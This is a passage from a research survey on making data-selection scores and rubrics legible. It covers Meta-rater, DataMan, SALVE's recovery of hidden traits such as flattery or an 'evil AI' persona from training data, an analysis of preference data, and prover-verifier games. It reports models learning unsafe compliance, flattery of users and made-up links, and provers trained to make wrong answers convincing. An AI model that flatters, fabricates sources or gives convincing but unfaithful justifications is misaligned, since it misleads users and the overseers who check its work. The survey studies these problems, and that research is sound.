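Equal weighting would give each score 4%, and 22 of the 25 learned weights lie between 3.7% and 5.6%, with educational value the highest. Small differences among these 22 mean little, partly because a score's effect on the ranking also depends on how much it varies between documents. The most informative result is that the method nearly dropped cleanliness (1.2%), average word length (0.7%) and writing style (0.05%). The low weight for writing style fits QuRating's results for polished writing.

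Publishing the weights solves one problem with rubrics, since anyone can then calculate which of two pages scores higher. But nobody could reach that result by reading the pages and thinking about 25 qualities at once.

### Criteria that a language model proposed

People chose nearly all of Meta-rater's criteria, but *DataMan* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked a language model to propose some. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. *DataMan* took the 2% of texts with the highest perplexity and the 2% with the lowest, and asked GPT-4 why each was so hard or easy to predict. After some refinement, GPT-4's explanations became 13 criteria, including accuracy, coherence, originality and topic focus. A fourteenth, the overall score, combines them.

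GPT-4 rated 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and a small model learned to copy the ratings with about 80% accuracy. The researchers used the small model to select 30 billion tokens and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on them. Training on text with the highest overall score gave an average of 49.1 over ten tasks, compared with 44.9 for random text and 46.7 for text selected by QuRating's educational value. Training on text with the lowest overall score gave 38.4.

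Each of the 13 criteria also beat random selection when used alone, with averages from 46.9 to 48.7. The similar results for "creativity" and "topic focus" suggest that the criteria overlap, or that something else in the procedure helped. For example, the researchers also balanced subject areas when selecting by a single criterion.

The criteria proved useful in training, but they don't describe perplexity, the measurement they came from. Most of them hardly correlate with it, and selecting texts by perplexity itself did worse than random selection. GPT-4 probably drew on general ideas about good writing when it explained the unusual texts.

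People can read these criteria, but there is little evidence that they would give the same ratings as GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of five annotators more than 95% of the time, but only on 20 documents chosen for being clearly good or clearly poor. The overall score also has no stated weights, so a person who accepts all 13 ratings still can't calculate it.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

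Both methods can find useful text only if some criterion on the list distinguishes it from useless text. If the sofa advertisement that DsDm ranked highly gets the same 25 scores as a useless one, the two will rank equally under any set of weights.

A longer list of criteria helps somewhat. Meta-rater's average rose from 46.4 with four criteria to 46.6 with 11 and 47.0 with 25, although differences this small could be partly chance. Its fitted function identifies the best weighting of the listed scores, but the procedure can't measure how much useful text that weighting misses compared with the best possible selection. Measuring that would require scoring the same documents for utility without relying on the list.

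### Describing what a dataset teaches

The second approach doesn't need a list. Hu and colleagues studied hidden traits in number lists and preference pairs, and developed a method, SALVE, meant to describe such a trait in ordinary sentences.

Suppose a teacher model has a system prompt telling it to love cats, and it writes lists of numbers. Many other prompts could go in front of the same model, but the teacher's own prompt should make those numbers most probable. Hu and colleagues prove this for an unlimited amount of data by splitting the loss into two parts:

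loss with prompt s = constant + difference between the model's answers with s and the teacher's answers

The difference is zero for the teacher's own prompt and, under mild conditions, positive for any other. Describing the dataset therefore becomes a search for the prompt that predicts it best. There are far too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE takes a shortcut:

1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 lists of adjustable numbers, called a soft prompt, and trains only those numbers to predict the dataset.
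2. It asks the same model to repeat its system prompt, which turns the soft prompt into sentences.
3. It builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it tries 16 possible next sentences for each of four drafts, and keeps the four results that best predict a sample of the data.

SALVE recovered text naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An earlier method that also asked the model to repeat a soft prompt did so in 7, and seven other methods never succeeded. In one of those seven, GPT-5.4-mini read examples from the dataset and suggested prompts, but it produced only generic instructions. With SALVE's texts as system prompts, the model named the animal in 88% of its answers, compared with 98% for the original prompts and 5% for the default one.

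SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had barely changed the student's preferences. Its text describes something in the data, which the student may or may not learn in a particular training run.

The method was much less reliable when the teacher's preference came from changes to its activations instead of its prompt. In about a third of those runs, the search found a text that named the animal but discarded it for a more generic one that predicted the data better.

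The results for preference data are more relevant to automated judges. Hu and colleagues selected 25,000 of 740,000 answer pairs by how strongly they agreed with a prompt demanding flattery, and made another selection with a prompt describing an evil AI. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. They then had a language model predict from each recovered text how training on the pairs would change behaviour. For almost every model, at least one of the three texts usually led to a correct prediction, while texts recovered from random pairs almost never did.

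Some of the texts were still hard to interpret. One included the line "I will only compliment you", followed by a warning about being judgmental about carbs. Another, from the same flattery data, included a film recommendation. A developer who didn't already know the answer would have to decide which of these remarks mattered.

The researchers built all these datasets around one strong effect. A utility score for web text probably favours many weaker qualities at once, and a single prompt may capture only the most prominent one. Hu and colleagues suggest recovering several prompts, each for a different part of the data.

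### What preference data reward

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a model's internal activations to predict what it will learn from preference pairs. They split the activations into many features with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained so that each feature ideally responds to one recognisable concept. They then group related features and compare how active each group is in the preferred and rejected answers. If a group is more active in the preferred answers, training should make the model express the group's concept more often. Another language model reads examples and writes a description of each group.

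They tested the predictions by training Llama 3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used public dataset. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed for patterns in the answers across the dataset, and 58% for patterns tied to a particular kind of request. These request types often make up only about 0.1% of the data, so training on them may have little measurable effect.

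The descriptions revealed problems that could not be seen in the preference labels. Some pairs rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe on standard tests. Other pairs encouraged it to flatter users who had speculative theories of physics, or to add links on sensitive topics. Nearly all of these links were made up.

However, the 90% figure is evidence for the features, not for their verbal labels, because the predictions came from the features' activity. An experiment on formatting tests the labels better. The researchers picked one habit at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables, and tried to stop the model from learning it. Most methods also reduced the other habits, so a detector labelled "bold" may have responded to heavy formatting in general. Methods based on the autoencoder's features were more specific, but they reduced formatting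 less overall.

Naming a problem also didn't guarantee that the researchers could fix it. The method that worked best for safety subtracts a concept's score from the reward:

new reward = old reward − λ × concept score

λ sets the strength of the correction, and a negative λ encourages the concept instead. The technique improved refusals of harmful requests fairly consistently in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For four problems tied to particular requests, the best available method reduced the behaviour on average, but only the drop in made-up links was statistically reliable. Dubious fan fiction, one of the other three problems, persisted even after the researchers filtered out matching examples. An earlier stage of training had contained many more such examples.

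### Rubrics learned from examples

A rubric can also come from examples of good and bad answers. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, show a language model pairs of answers with the better one marked, and ask which checks would tell them apart. This produces a bank of about a thousand checks. A small network then selects the checks that suit each request, and the method learns a weight for each check:

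margin = sum over the checks of (relevance to the request × weight × verdict)

A verdict is positive if the check favours the first answer and negative if it favours the second, so a positive margin means the first answer wins. The method then finds pairs that the rubric judged wrongly or barely got right and writes new checks for them. After three rounds, it judges new answers with the six most relevant checks.

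The training data record preferences between answers, not effects on another model, so this puts preferences into words rather than utility in the narrow sense. The results below are for RubricBench's difficult answer pairs, with the same language model as judge each time.

| Rubric | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2 |
| Written by the judge | 59.0 |
| Learned checks, all with equal weight | 64.3 |
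| Learned checks with learned weights | 82.8 |
| Written by people | 83.1 |

The learned rubrics nearly match the human ones, but much of their advantage comes from the weights. A person who read the six checks without the weights would often predict the wrong winner.

The two kinds of rubric can also apply different standards despite their similar accuracy. On 26.8% of the pairs, only one was right, and each was right in about half of those cases. When one user asked for help polishing a personal statement, the learned rubric favoured a neat list of suggestions, while the human-written rubric correctly required a revised statement. In another case, the human-written rubric rewarded completeness and so favoured an email full of things the user hadn't asked for. The learned rubrics were less accurate on safety questions, at 83.8% compared with 92.5%. Sun and colleagues did not use the learned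 rubrics to train a policy.

*ARCANE* (Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht, 2026) comes closer to a utility criterion, because it scores a rubric by how well another model performs with it. A manager model asks a client questions and writes a rubric of about 12 weighted checks. A worker model uses the rubric to complete an office task, such as preparing a spreadsheet or report. Training rewards the manager when the worker's output is better.

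On 44 new tasks, the worker made eight attempts at each and the system picked the best one. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.58 without a rubric, 0.74 with the learned rubrics and 0.81 with rubrics written by experts. With one attempt, the scores were 0.58, 0.62 and 0.70. The experts' rubrics had an advantage because they also determined the scores.

The client was a language model simulating someone whose preferences matched the experts' rubric. The experiment therefore shows that a manager can recover a standard someone had already written down. Describing a utility score that nobody has put into words is harder. Masters and colleagues also warn that the manager could learn checks that tend to accompany good work without contributing to it.

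### Retraining on the words alone

A description can sound right and still miss what made the selected data useful. A direct test is to set the learned score aside, select data by the words alone and retrain:

1. Train one model on random examples and another on examples chosen by the learned score.
2. Write a description of what the score favours.
3. Give only the description to people, or to a judge that has never seen the score, and have them select the same amount of data from the same pool.
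4. Train a third model on their selection and compare the three.

The result is the share of the gain that survives:

share = (words − random) / (learned score − random)

Suppose, as an invented example, that random selection gives a benchmark score of 28, selection by the learned score gives 32, and selection by a written description of the learned score gives 31. The description then achieves (31 − 28)/(32 − 28), or three quarters, of the learned score's gain over random selection. The other quarter could be lost because the description leaves something out or because it is applied incorrectly.

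The test needs repeated training runs, because if each of the three results could be off by half a point, the true share could be anywhere from half to all of the gain. It also helps to check whether the two selections contain the same examples. If selecting by the words yields different examples that work just as well, the words don't describe the learned score accurately. But the developer may no longer need that score and could select by the words, which would then be a legible criterion chosen for its results.

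Meta-rater, DataMan, SALVE, the study of Dolci and the papers on the two rubric methods do not include this test. Hu and colleagues showed that their recovered texts reproduce a trait when used as prompts, which is easier than selecting new data with the same effect. Wettig, Lo and colleagues came closest, finding that copying a filter's mix of topics and formats kept most of the gain for FineWeb-Edu but much less for the DCLM classifier. The same test on DsDm's scores or a DataRater's would show how much of their benefit people can describe.

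### The cost of making answers checkable

Requiring a model to be legible can make it less accurate. Kirchner and colleagues measured this effect in 2024 with a prover–verifier game, in which a prover model writes solutions to mathematical problems and a weaker verifier learns to recognise the correct ones. Sometimes the prover must make a wrong answer convincing, which forces the verifier to become harder to fool. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained this way solved 60% of grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues called the difference a "legibility tax".

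Kim and Lee avoid this loss of accuracy by training in two steps. A solver first learns only to get the right answer. A separate translator then learns to rewrite the solver's solutions so that the verifier can check them, without changing the answer. In their experiments with Llama 2-7B, the solver's accuracy was 57.0% and the translated solutions' was 56.9%. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, but they note that its prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap.

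The translated solutions generally became shorter and more structured, but no one tested whether people found them easier to check. The verifier was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and text that suits such a model may not suit a person.

Kim and Lee call a translation "faithful" if it gives the same final answer as the solver. That is enough for mathematics, because a valid proof is valid however the solver found the answer, but it would not be enough for a utility score. A translator could learn to give a sensible reason for every page kept, and a person could confirm that each page fits its reason, even if the score depended on something else.
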